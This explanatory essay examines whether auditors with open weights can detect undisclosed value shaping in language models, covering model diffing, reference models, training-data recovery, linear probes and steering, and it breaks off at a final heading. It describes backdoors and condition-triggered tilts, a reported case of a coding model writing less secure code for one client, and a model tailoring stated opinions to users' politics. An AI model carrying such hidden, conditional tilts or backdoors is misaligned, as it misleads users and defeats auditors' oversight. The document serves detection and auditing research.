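# Can open weights expose values trained into a language model?

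## Value shaping and what a release of weights contains

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run, usually without the training data. Before either kind of release, the developer trains the model further so that it works as an assistant. Value shaping is the part of this training that changes which people, products, views or outcomes the model favours in its answers. Every developer of an assistant does some value shaping, but developers do not always disclose it. Whether an outsider who downloads the weights can find undisclosed value shaping is partly a technical question and partly a question of what counts as finding it.

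Suppose a developer releases a chat model after training it to write slightly less favourably about one senator. In a summary of the senator's career, the model puts the failed bill ahead of the one that passed. In a ranking of ten politicians, it places the senator sixth instead of fifth. It does not insult the senator or refuse questions, and no single answer would strike a reader as odd. The model card, the document that describes a release, doesn't mention any of this. An auditor would notice refusals within the first dozen questions, but might not notice a tilt this small in the first thousand. The auditor also has no reason to ask about this senator.

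### From base model to chat model

Training first uses a very large body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A base model is not neutral. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that base models reproduce the patterns in their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxicity. So a base model already has some average tone towards the senator, picked up from news stories and forum posts, and shaping changes that tone.

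The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into a chat model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common three-step recipe. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards the kinds of answers that score well. The scores can come from a fixed rule, such as a check on a maths answer, or from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

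A rule that compares two numbers leaves little room for opinions about senators. The other inputs leave plenty:

- Example answers. Someone writes or selects the responses, and those that mention the senator can be a shade cooler than the rest.
- Preference labels. Raters, or the instructions they work from, can favour the less flattering of two answers.
- Reward models. A developer can borrow one. The team behind *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described post-training recipe, took only the prompts from a public set of human preferences and let an open reward model built elsewhere generate all the rewards for that stage. Any lean in a borrowed reward model can pass into the chat model without the developer knowing of it.
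- Written principles. In constitutional methods, which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists among the usual post-training techniques, the developer writes rules down and a model judges or revises answers by them.
- Distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs. According to a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens from American models. The agencies worry about stolen capabilities, but answers carry judgments along with skills, and a student model can learn both.

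Two of these routes, the borrowed reward model and distillation, can produce a tilt that nobody at the releasing company chose.

### Three kinds of shaping

Value shaping is easiest to see when the developer declares it and applies it to everyone all the time. For instance, a developer might publish a rule that the model should stay even-handed on contested political questions. An auditor then knows where to look and only has to check whether the model complies.

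The tilt in the senator case is undisclosed and general. It appears whenever the senator comes up, whoever asks and in whatever language, so anyone who asks about the senator often enough can measure it, but testers must first know to ask. In the best recent measurements of political lean, testers knew the topics in advance because China's rules on political content are public. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed official positions instead, so counting refusals would have missed most of the lean. Some of the Chinese models also criticised their government sharply, and some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives, so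 the developer's nationality is a poor substitute for measurement.

Shaping that is both undisclosed and conditional is the hardest to detect, because an auditor has to guess the condition as well as the topic. The model writes about the senator as it did before the shaping unless the condition holds, such as when the question is in Spanish or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) mentions a newsroom. Backdoors and secret loyalties are examples of this kind of shaping.

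A possible real case involves code rather than politicians. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, describes a test by the company Hirundo of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. Hirundo had the model write the same small web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client. According to the site's Chinese version, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), ready-made attacks broke into 70% of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. These figures call for caution because Hirundo picked the task with the clearest gap out of eleven and earns money by evaluating and correcting models, and the site had found no outside replication by 1 November. The test still shows how a conditional difference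 can go unnoticed. Someone who tested the model with a single client in the prompt would have seen a small model writing insecure code, which is normal for small models.

### What the numbers in a release are

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The weights are the numbers set during training, often billions of them, arranged in large grids called matrices. They stay the same whatever text the model is given. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular text, so they change with the text. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position has a running list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its own result to that list. A "direction" in a model, such as a stance direction along which texts with opposed views separate, is usually a direction in the space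 of such lists.

At the end of this process, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) subtract the base model's logit for a token from the fine-tuned model's logit for the same token after the same text. A positive result means that fine-tuning raised the token's score. Comparisons of this kind, whether of outputs, activations or weights, are called model diffing.

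In a made-up example, a base model can continue "The senator's record on health care is" with only "solid" or "mixed". It gives them equal logits, so each has a probability of 50%. Shaping raises the logit of "mixed" by 0.2, which raises its probability to about 55%. An auditor with both sets of weights can read off the 0.2 difference after running each model once. With only a chat window, the auditor would have to count answers, and would need about 1,600 from each model to tell 55% from 50% for this sentence alone (at 5% significance and 80% power).

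KL divergence reduces such a comparison to a single number. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between each token's probabilities under the two models, weighting each token by its probability under one of them. Identical models score zero, and the example scores about 0.005. Developers often penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning, so a shaped model may stay close to its predecessor by design. KL divergence also doesn't measure how important a change is. A model that has only learned to open its answers with a greeting can score far higher than the senator model.

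Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can change all the weights or only train a small addition to them, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. Some people publish the adapter as a separate file, so the change can be inspected directly. Others merge it into the weights, and then the change can be recovered only by comparing them with the originals.

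### What an auditor can compute at each level of access

How much an auditor can learn about a model's values depends largely on what they have access to. The levels of access below build on one another. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

| The auditor has | The auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| A chat interface | How often answers praise, criticise or refuse, within sampling error; the same rates for other models |
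| Output probabilities as well | The probability of a given next word without repeated sampling; small shifts between two versions, if the provider offers both |
| The weights | Every logit and activation for any text; linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations); steering (adding or removing a direction while the model writes, to see what it causes); the effect of further fine-tuning |
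| The weights and the base model | Differences in logits, activations and weights between the two, and so the combined effect of post-training |
| The weights, intermediate checkpoints and training data | The stage at which a change appeared; the training examples that mention the senator; the result of retraining without them |

Most outside evaluators have the access described in the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access through questions and answers alone as typical of current third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this access is limited because sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs. They call it black-box access and contrast it with white-box access, which lets the evaluator examine the model's activations and other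 internals.

People who download open weights have white-box access in that sense, but definitions of the term vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include the training data and the training pipeline, and add that real investigators often have weights without data. Charnock and colleagues put information about training on a separate scale. Under their scheme, a typical open release gives an outsider nearly full access to the model but very little information about its training. For example, the auditor of the senator model can inspect all of its weights but can't see the example answers used to train it.

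The base model makes the biggest practical difference because it is the natural reference to compare the suspect model against. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, relies on open weights for this reason. Models sold only through an interface come without a base version, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of post-training from the model's other peculiarities.

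Few releases reach the bottom row. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open Swiss model released with its base model, a checkpoint for each post-training stage, the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage and the data mixtures. An auditor with this material could search it for the senator's name. That would catch crude shaping, but examples can change a model in ways that their wording does not suggest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests whether an auditing model can read a sample of post-training data and predict what surprising behaviour the data would instil.

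A company that serves a model to the public can add a system prompt and filters, which are not part of the weights. According to the Chinese anoni.net report, the public research project SpeechMap received so many errors from Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max in 2025 that it suspected a further layer of censorship in the service. An audit of the weights cannot find this kind of shaping, but it lets auditors examine the model without those additions.

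### Four things an audit might find

The weakest finding from comparing two models' weights is that something changed. This is nearly useless when the reference is a base model, because every chat model differs from its base model. It is more informative when the reference is a closer relative, such as the previous version of the same chat model.

A more useful audit would identify what changed, in this case that answers about this senator became cooler. That is a bigger step than it seems. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of two small language models, one of them poisoned, and asked it to pick the poisoned one without running any code. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poisoning had happened during the original training, but in only 7 of 10 when it had happened during later fine-tuning. Random guessing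 would do at least that well about one time in six. Even then, Astra mostly concluded that the fine-tuned model had learned to stop early. The researchers conclude that frontier models can often tell which model is suspicious, but not what it does.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a related failure. A language model judged fine-tuned models one at a time and flagged 2 of the 17 with a backdoor and none of the 21 clean ones. It had often found the altered output but would not call this a backdoor without finding the trigger. That standard of proof is defensible, but it led the judge to miss most of the backdoored models.

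The auditor next has to show that the change is a preference. Cooler answers about the senator could also come from newer facts (a conviction, perhaps) or from extra caution about all politicians. To rule these out, the auditor would check that the tilt appears for this senator but not for comparable ones, and that it recurs in rankings, summaries and drafted speeches. A tilt that appears only on a questionnaire is weak evidence of a preference. A matched control, trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers, would help by showing how much tilt arises by accident. The wording of the test also matters. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which response was expected.

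The last possible finding is that someone intended the change, but weights are weak evidence of intent. According to the Chinese report, Hirundo concedes that it cannot tell from its study whether anyone introduced the code gap deliberately.

### Who is asking

Companies that build on a downloaded model mostly need to know what it does, whether or not anyone intended it. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, from October 2026, put Qwen's downloads at over 3 billion and named Airbnb and Uber among its users. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into such use. They warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that a model can pass into other products under a new name. The committees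 also want an American alternative built, so they have a stake in the findings, but the warning about ordinary evaluations would apply to a model from any country.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave US agencies until March 2026 to add new requirements to their procurement policies. One is that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. This is a harder test, because the senator model would break the rule only if someone could show intent. But the memo advises agencies, where practicable, not to make vendors disclose weights, and has them ask for model cards, usage policies and similar documents. Free open-source models fall outside the contract rules, so agencies have the weights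 but no vendor to question. The memo recommends that agencies do their own due diligence before using these models.

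## Choosing a reference model and comparing answers

An auditor of the senator model first chooses a model to compare it with. An unenthusiastic paragraph about the senator proves little by itself, since the base model may have been just as unenthusiastic. The ideal reference is a model that went through the same training without any shaping of its views on the senator. Outsiders almost never have one, so they choose from a few approximations, and each comparison isolates something different.

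| Reference model | What the difference includes | What the difference misses |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Everything that post-training did | Shaping already present in the base model |
| A checkpoint from partway through post-training | The effect of the later stages | The effect of the earlier stages |
| An earlier release of the same chat model | Whatever the developer changed between releases | Any tilt that both releases share |
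| Another chat model built on the same base | Differences between two post-training recipes | Any tilt that both recipes produce |

The base model is the usual choice, but the comparison is noisy because post-training also teaches a model to answer questions, hedge, refuse and keep to a format, and any of these can change a measure of opinion. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5. The probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. People use WildChat to teach models to follow instructions, and its neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides. An auditor with only the base and finished models would see a large shift on a political topic and could not tell that it was a side effect.

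Using an earlier release as the reference removes much of this noise, since both models can already hold a conversation. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes an official release that replaces a preview of the same model, so anyone who kept the preview can compare the two. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared two versions of xAI's Grok through its interface. The newer version no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones, while its average position stayed flat. But if the senator tilt has been there since the first release, comparing releases will not reveal it.

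### Which references are public in late 2026

Most auditors have to work with two models, the base and the final version. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *WARP* that the vast majority of releases offer both sets of weights but no record of the training between them. DeepSeek, for example, lists V4-Flash-Base next to the chat model V4-Flash in its V4 collection, and its model card puts the V4 weights under the permissive MIT licence. The base has 284 billion parameters, according to the download table on DeepSeek's model page, so running it requires several data-centre GPUs.

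Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Google have also published base models. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) compared one from each (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B) with the same developer's final model. These models date from 2024 and 2025. A developer that published a base model for one generation or size may not do so for the next, so an auditor has to check the model card for the exact model.

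The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes much more. Its *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists separate downloads for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the later stages. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the institute has also released the base model's training data and the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3.1 32B Think. Apertus 1.5 and Instella-MoE, described earlier, are among the few other releases that are this open.

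The label "base" is not always reliable. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions. The GLM 4 base model's preferences among countries had a spread of about 20 percentage points, against 2 to 9 for the other six, and post-training narrowed its spread but widened theirs. They suspect that the developer had already mixed instruction-style data into the base model's training, but could not verify it. Such mixing is becoming more common, according to Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. If the senator examples were added at that stage, both the base and chat models would have the tilt, and comparing them would not reveal it.

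### Recovering post-training data from the weights

An auditor who lacks the post-training data can try to recover some of it. The simplest method doesn't need a base model. During post-training, developers introduce the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue from there, a million times. They then used an embedding model, which scores how similar two texts are in meaning, to find the closest match to each result in the public training set. Many results were near-copies of real training examples with a few numbers or answer options changed. A search for matching strings would have missed at least nine in ten of them.

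The recovered examples also work as training data. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B base model on about 930,000 of them. The resulting model scored close to one trained on the real data on most of eight benchmarks, but it scored only 50% on instruction following, where the model trained on the real data scored 66%. The method also recovered questions from a model trained with reinforcement learning. This is surprising because reinforcement learning does not directly reward a model for reproducing its prompts.

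The model was more likely to reproduce examples that had many near-duplicates or resembled its earlier training, so the audit's few hundred senator examples among nearly a million might never surface. Barbero and colleagues could check each result against a published dataset, but an auditor without access to the dataset could not distinguish a remembered example from an invented one. The auditor could still use the recovered prompts to build a rough matched control by having another model write ordinary answers to them and training the base model on the prompts and answers. Barbero and colleagues did not test this.

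Two other methods work backwards from the difference between the base and final weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large public corpus for texts that would have moved the base weights towards the final ones. Let θ₀ be the base weights, θ₁ the final weights and *u*(*x*) the change that a training step on text *x* would make to the base weights. The method adds texts to a set one at a time, aiming to maximise the sum of *u*(*x*) · (θ₁ − θ₀). It also repeats the calculation at points interpolated between the two models, which substitute for the missing checkpoints.

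With 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way, a model reached 80% accuracy at sorting news by topic, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real data. But the chosen texts need not resemble the originals. In the tests on Llama 3.2 3B, their measured distance from the real data was 1.329, almost the same as the 1.331 for random texts. An auditor could therefore find texts that have the right effect on the model and still learn almost nothing about what the developer's examples contained.

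Huang and colleagues estimate only the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. One test used Yelp reviews grouped by star rating, so the method in effect estimated how favourable the training text was, which is close to what the senator's auditor wants to know. On BERT, a small model from 2018, its estimates of each rating's share were off by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.149 for guessing equal shares. However, the reviews made up the whole training set, and the auditor would need labelled samples from the same source as the training text. Huang and colleagues also tested only BERT and the similarly small GPT-2, and the errors were larger on GPT-2.

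### Putting a question to a base model

The second step is to ask both models the same questions. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as Timoneda points out. So if it fails to give an opinion, an auditor can't infer from that whether it leans one way.

Researchers get around this by writing prompts that an answer would naturally continue. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" after the question. AlDahoul and Zaki put four worked examples before the question and end the prompt with "Answer:". The base and chat models then often receive slightly different prompts, so the auditor has to show that the difference in wording isn't producing the result. Bladon and Bent gave their chat models a sentence acknowledging both sides, to reduce refusals, and left it out for the base models. When they removed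 it for Qwen and Mistral, or added it for the base models too, the results changed by at most about 0.3, compared with a main effect of 3 on the same scale.

Bladon and Bent measured which countries a model favours. In each of 79 scenarios, two countries clash (for example, one shoots down the other's aircraft), and the model answers A or B to say which acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked which acted less justifiably, then kept the 31 scenarios in which the preference usually flipped as it should. They expressed the preference as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

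Comparing the probabilities of A and B only works if the model gives those letters appreciable probability. Mistral's base model gave them a combined 0.04%, so its apparent neutrality means very little. GLM's chat model almost always began its answer with a line break, which at first looked like a refusal. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, often began with an opening bracket. Before Bladon and Bent corrected for this, its chat model scored −0.22 on favouring China, compared with −0.47 for its base model, an apparent shift towards China. When they supplied the bracket themselves, the chat model scored −0.72, which reversed the shift.

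After these corrections, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had the largest shift by far. In English, its base model was roughly neutral, at −0.15, and its chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved six of the seven families in the direction expected from the developer's home country, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With so few families, the count alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias comes from post-training, but concede that post-training may instead have made an existing bias visible to a multiple-choice test. Any comparison of a base model's answers with a chat model's leaves that possibility open.

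### Multiple choice and free writing can disagree

A questionnaire forces a model to take a side, and people rarely use models that way. Timoneda cites two audits. In one, 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. In the other, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda. An auditor who had run only the referenda would have found little of the left-wing bias that the questionnaires showed.

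In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) ask models to write texts about 60 political issues, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, instead of answering questionnaires. Each of four models received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and another model labelled the stance of each text. On issues concerning China, 13% of Qwen-3's English texts were mostly or entirely favourable and 27% were mostly or entirely critical. In Chinese the figures were 39% and 11%. Qwen-3's free writing in English thus leaned against China, whereas an earlier and smaller Qwen leaned heavily towards it in Bladon and Bent's forced choices. The models and topics differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of format. But within Bladon and Bent's study, Qwen 2.5 picked China and its opponents almost equally often when it could first write a sentence or two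 of reasoning, though its log-odds still favoured China by 0.84.

Stance labels on free writing can also miss a preference that affects every paragraph slightly. Between 43% and 67% of the texts in Lim and Röttger's study were labeled "neutral", and the senator model's summaries probably would be as well, since their only slant is mentioning the failed bill before the successful one. Forced choices can exaggerate a preference that hardly affects ordinary use, so it makes sense to run both tests and treat a disagreement between them as a finding about the model.

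### Whom a fact-checking model believes

AlDahoul and Zaki's study, from October 2026, is unusually careful about what counts as a change. They asked whether post-training makes a fact-checking model more likely to doubt a claim when the person who posted it has a lower-status job. They took claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, attached invented profiles of the person posting ("line cook", "CPA at a regional firm"), and measured the probabilities each model gave to "True" and "False". The main comparison covered six model families and 1,792 claims, with about 30,000 prompts for each checkpoint.

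Doubt of lower-status posters rose reliably in only two families, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B. Both use versions of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. The increases were 0.023 and 0.021, each less than one percentage point, on a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 points. Tülu-3 70B starts from the same Llama 3.1 base as Meta's own chat model, which changed by only −0.002, so the base model can't be the sole cause. Comparing base and chat versions within one family could not have shown this. In Tülu-3 70B, the increase was 0.012 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 at the end of post-training.

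An effect this small could easily be an accident of training, so the researchers also measured how much training had changed the model's reactions to details unrelated to truth, such as a poster's star sign or pet. One favourite-colour emoji shifted answers by as much as 0.029, more than the job did. They therefore counted a job effect only if it was clearly larger than the typical change for such details. OLMo-2's effect barely met this standard (the adjusted interval runs from 0.002 to 0.044), but it had also appeared in two earlier runs.

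They also checked that each model answered in the right format, could tell true claims from false ones, and doubted posters with a record of false posts. Five of the eleven models tried across the project failed at least one check. One was Olmo 3.1 32B, which put 3% or less of its probability on the answer words after post-training. It comes from perhaps the best-documented series available, so even a very open release can be unusable for a particular test.

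How bad the change looks depends on the reference. OLMo-2's base model was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters. The poster's job altered the verdict in about 2% of pairs. When it did, the base model favoured the lower-status poster by a net 0.9 points, and the final model favoured neither. Post-training therefore mostly removed a leniency in the verdicts, and it created a slight bias against lower-status posters only in the underlying probabilities.

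The institute has published OLMo-2's fine-tuning data, so AlDahoul and Zaki could search all 866,138 conversations for the cause. Only 57 contained a claim attributed to someone with a named lower-status job, and no source in the data consistently paired such jobs with doubting replies. They think the cause is probably spread across the data. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that published data would settle such questions, but AlDahoul and Zaki did not run the decisive test of retraining the model without the examples most likely to be responsible.

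### Which stage sets a model's stance

In OLMo-2 the reversal appeared at supervised fine-tuning, and Bhatia and colleagues find more generally that this stage has the largest effect on a model's values. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Their "drift magnitude" is the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints. "Drift time" is the fraction of training needed for that probability to come close to its highest or lowest level.

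The 38-point rise in neutral answers on immigration had a drift time of 0.09, so it was nearly complete after a tenth of the fine-tuning. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, hardly changed neutral answers but raised supportive ones by 15 points. Each shift matches the majority stance in its dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

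They then applied preference optimisation with two popular datasets and described the further drift as minimal, though some of the shifts they report are larger than that suggests. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and by 27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO. Still, the stances from fine-tuning persisted on most topics, probably because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differ in style and seldom in the position they take.

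A developer who wanted to shape values at this stage could choose pairs of answers that take opposing positions. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 such pairs. When they marked the supportive answer as better, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration, SimPO produced 0.15 and PPO produced none. PPO penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. If the auditor can get only one intermediate checkpoint, the one after supervised fine-tuning is probably the most useful, but finding no trained-in values there would not rule out their being added in later stages.

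### Regional versions of one model

People also fine-tune released models for particular countries. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested whether such models share their intended users' politics. In June 2026 they compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models built on it: Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian; Saiga, adapted for Russian; and MamayLM, a model for Ukraine from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. For each of ten Russian narratives about the war, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, the models divided 100% between the narrative and the factual position. The prompts were in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and used two formats. One asked for ranked arguments from a neutral historian, and the other casually asked for a few sentences on each side.

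In Russian, with the historian format, Saiga gave the factual position in 78% of its answers on average, MamayLM in 77.5%, Gemma in 70% and Lapa in 50.5%. The Ukrainian-oriented Lapa was the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and the Russian-oriented Saiga was the most resistant. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the factual position in 30% of its answers and Saiga in 95%. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training text contained little political argument, but this is a guess, since they did not examine the data.

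The paper reports most results as deviations from the average of the four models. This is a poor reference, because one low scorer makes the other three look better. Measured against Gemma instead, MamayLM is 7.5 points more resistant in the historian format and 6.5 points less resistant in the casual one, so whether it looks better or worse than Gemma depends on how the user asks. Gemma gave 75% to the view that Ukrainians are a distinct nation in the casual format but 35% in the historian format, where it had just written that the evidence for that view was much stronger.

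The paper calls Gemma the base model but doesn't specify whether this was the pretrained version or Google's chat version. The chat version seems more likely because the model followed long instructions well. If it was the chat version and the other three models started from the pretrained one, their differences from Gemma also include the effects of Google's post-training. The five repetitions always gave the same number, so each score is effectively a single answer.

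### The auditor has to know what to ask

AlDahoul and Zaki were able to find an effect of less than one percentage point because they had decided in advance to look at jobs. Neither Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions nor Lim and Röttger's 36,000 prompts would reveal the tilt in answers about the senator, because none of them is about that senator.

An auditor could test every sitting senator without much computing time, since AlDahoul and Zaki's work on open models took about 30 GPU-hours in total. But the model could just as well have been trained to slant its answers about a company, a medicine or a border dispute, and testing more subjects produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 names at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look suspicious by chance, and a threshold strict enough to exclude those may also miss a tilt as small as the senator's.

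The list of questions has to cover different kinds of users as well as topics. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user's politics came up in small talk. Claude gave its position on abortion to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else. An auditor whose questions revealed nothing about the user would have recorded that the model declines to take sides. A bias might also appear only in Spanish, or only for newsrooms, so the auditor would have to repeat the whole list under each of those conditions to find it.

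## Probing for stance directions

An auditor who has the weights can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. The senator model's activations might clearly separate praise of the senator from criticism, even when its summaries read as neutral. Researchers look for such a separation by training linear probes on the activations. A successful probe yields a stance direction, and the auditor can then score any new text by where its activations fall along that direction.

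### From labelled tweets to a direction

The most fully described example concerns parties rather than one politician. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. It has six steps:

1. Collect texts with known labels. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by the author's party.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations. Tam saved the residual stream at the last token of each tweet, after each of the model's 32 layers. Each recording is a list *h* of 4,096 numbers.
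3. Fit a probe at every layer. Logistic regression looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring 1/(1 + *e*^−(*h*·*w* + *b*)) close to 1 for Republican tweets and close to 0 for Democratic ones. Here *h*·*w* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
4. Choose a layer. Tam compared the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one (0.5 is guessing). It was at most 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and rose little after that. Tam chose layer 18, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.935, because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output.
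5. Score new prompts with *s* = *h*·*w*. Higher scores should mean more Republican-sounding text.
6. Steer. Add a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes, or remove the part of them that lies along *w*, and see whether the text changes.

When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and many tweets aren't partisan, but the gap between this accuracy and the probe's AUC suggests that the activations contain more information about party than the model's answers do. Some of the probe's success may come from recognising individual writers, since Tam does not report keeping each member's tweets in the same cross-validation fold.

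Steering worked, but unevenly. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system. When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman, apparently without basis. But it opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it, and its advice on home energy hardly changed. Tam tried 150 political prompts and describes the changes as systematic, but gives examples and no success rate.

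### Partisan scores before and after post-training

A companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), uses the same direction to compare the chat model with its base model. Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is", and scored each at layer 18. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the chat model. The standard deviation was 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the chat model.

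The writing changed in a similar way. The base model finished a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The chat model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

To see what made up the scores, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and each text could use 64 of them. Tam took the features that best distinguished the parties, read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each one, and picked out five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. These five activated occasionally in the base model, but in the chat model they were all at zero on all 84 prompts.

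Tam also steered the models along single features. Pushing along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes from these results that post-training did not erase the partisan structure but disconnected it from the output. The chat model's neutrality would then be fragile, and Tam worries that a conversation that reveals the user's party could undo it.

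### Why a score of 0.169 is not a lean

The chat model's answers did not sound more Republican than the Republicans in Congress, despite its higher average score. The model averaged 0.169 across the 84 prompts, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones.

The autoencoder helps to explain the number. It expresses each activation as a constant, plus the active features, plus an error, and multiplying each part by *w* gives its share of the score:

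| Part of the activation | Contribution to the average score |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 |
| Features | 0.041 |
| Error | 0.013 |
| Total (before rounding of the parts) | 0.169 |

The constant adds the same 0.114 to the abortion prompt and the steak prompt, so it cannot be an opinion about either. About 34 features pushed the score towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it the other way by 0.191. Most of the small difference came from one feature, which responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal phrasing. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most. Chat models learn to write in this style, so the feature raises the score without any change of opinion.

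The published figures don't fit Tam's explanation that the constant comes from the average position of the congressional tweets. The average over all tweets has to lie between −0.086 and 0.080, and 0.114 is above both. Wherever the constant comes from, zero is not a natural midpoint on this scale, because the formula for *s* leaves out the probe's own constant *b*. The boundary between the parties therefore falls at −*b*, which need not be zero. An auditor of the senator model should compare scores for the senator with scores for similar politicians on the same prompts, so that anything the scores share cancels out.

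### Does the disconnection hold up?

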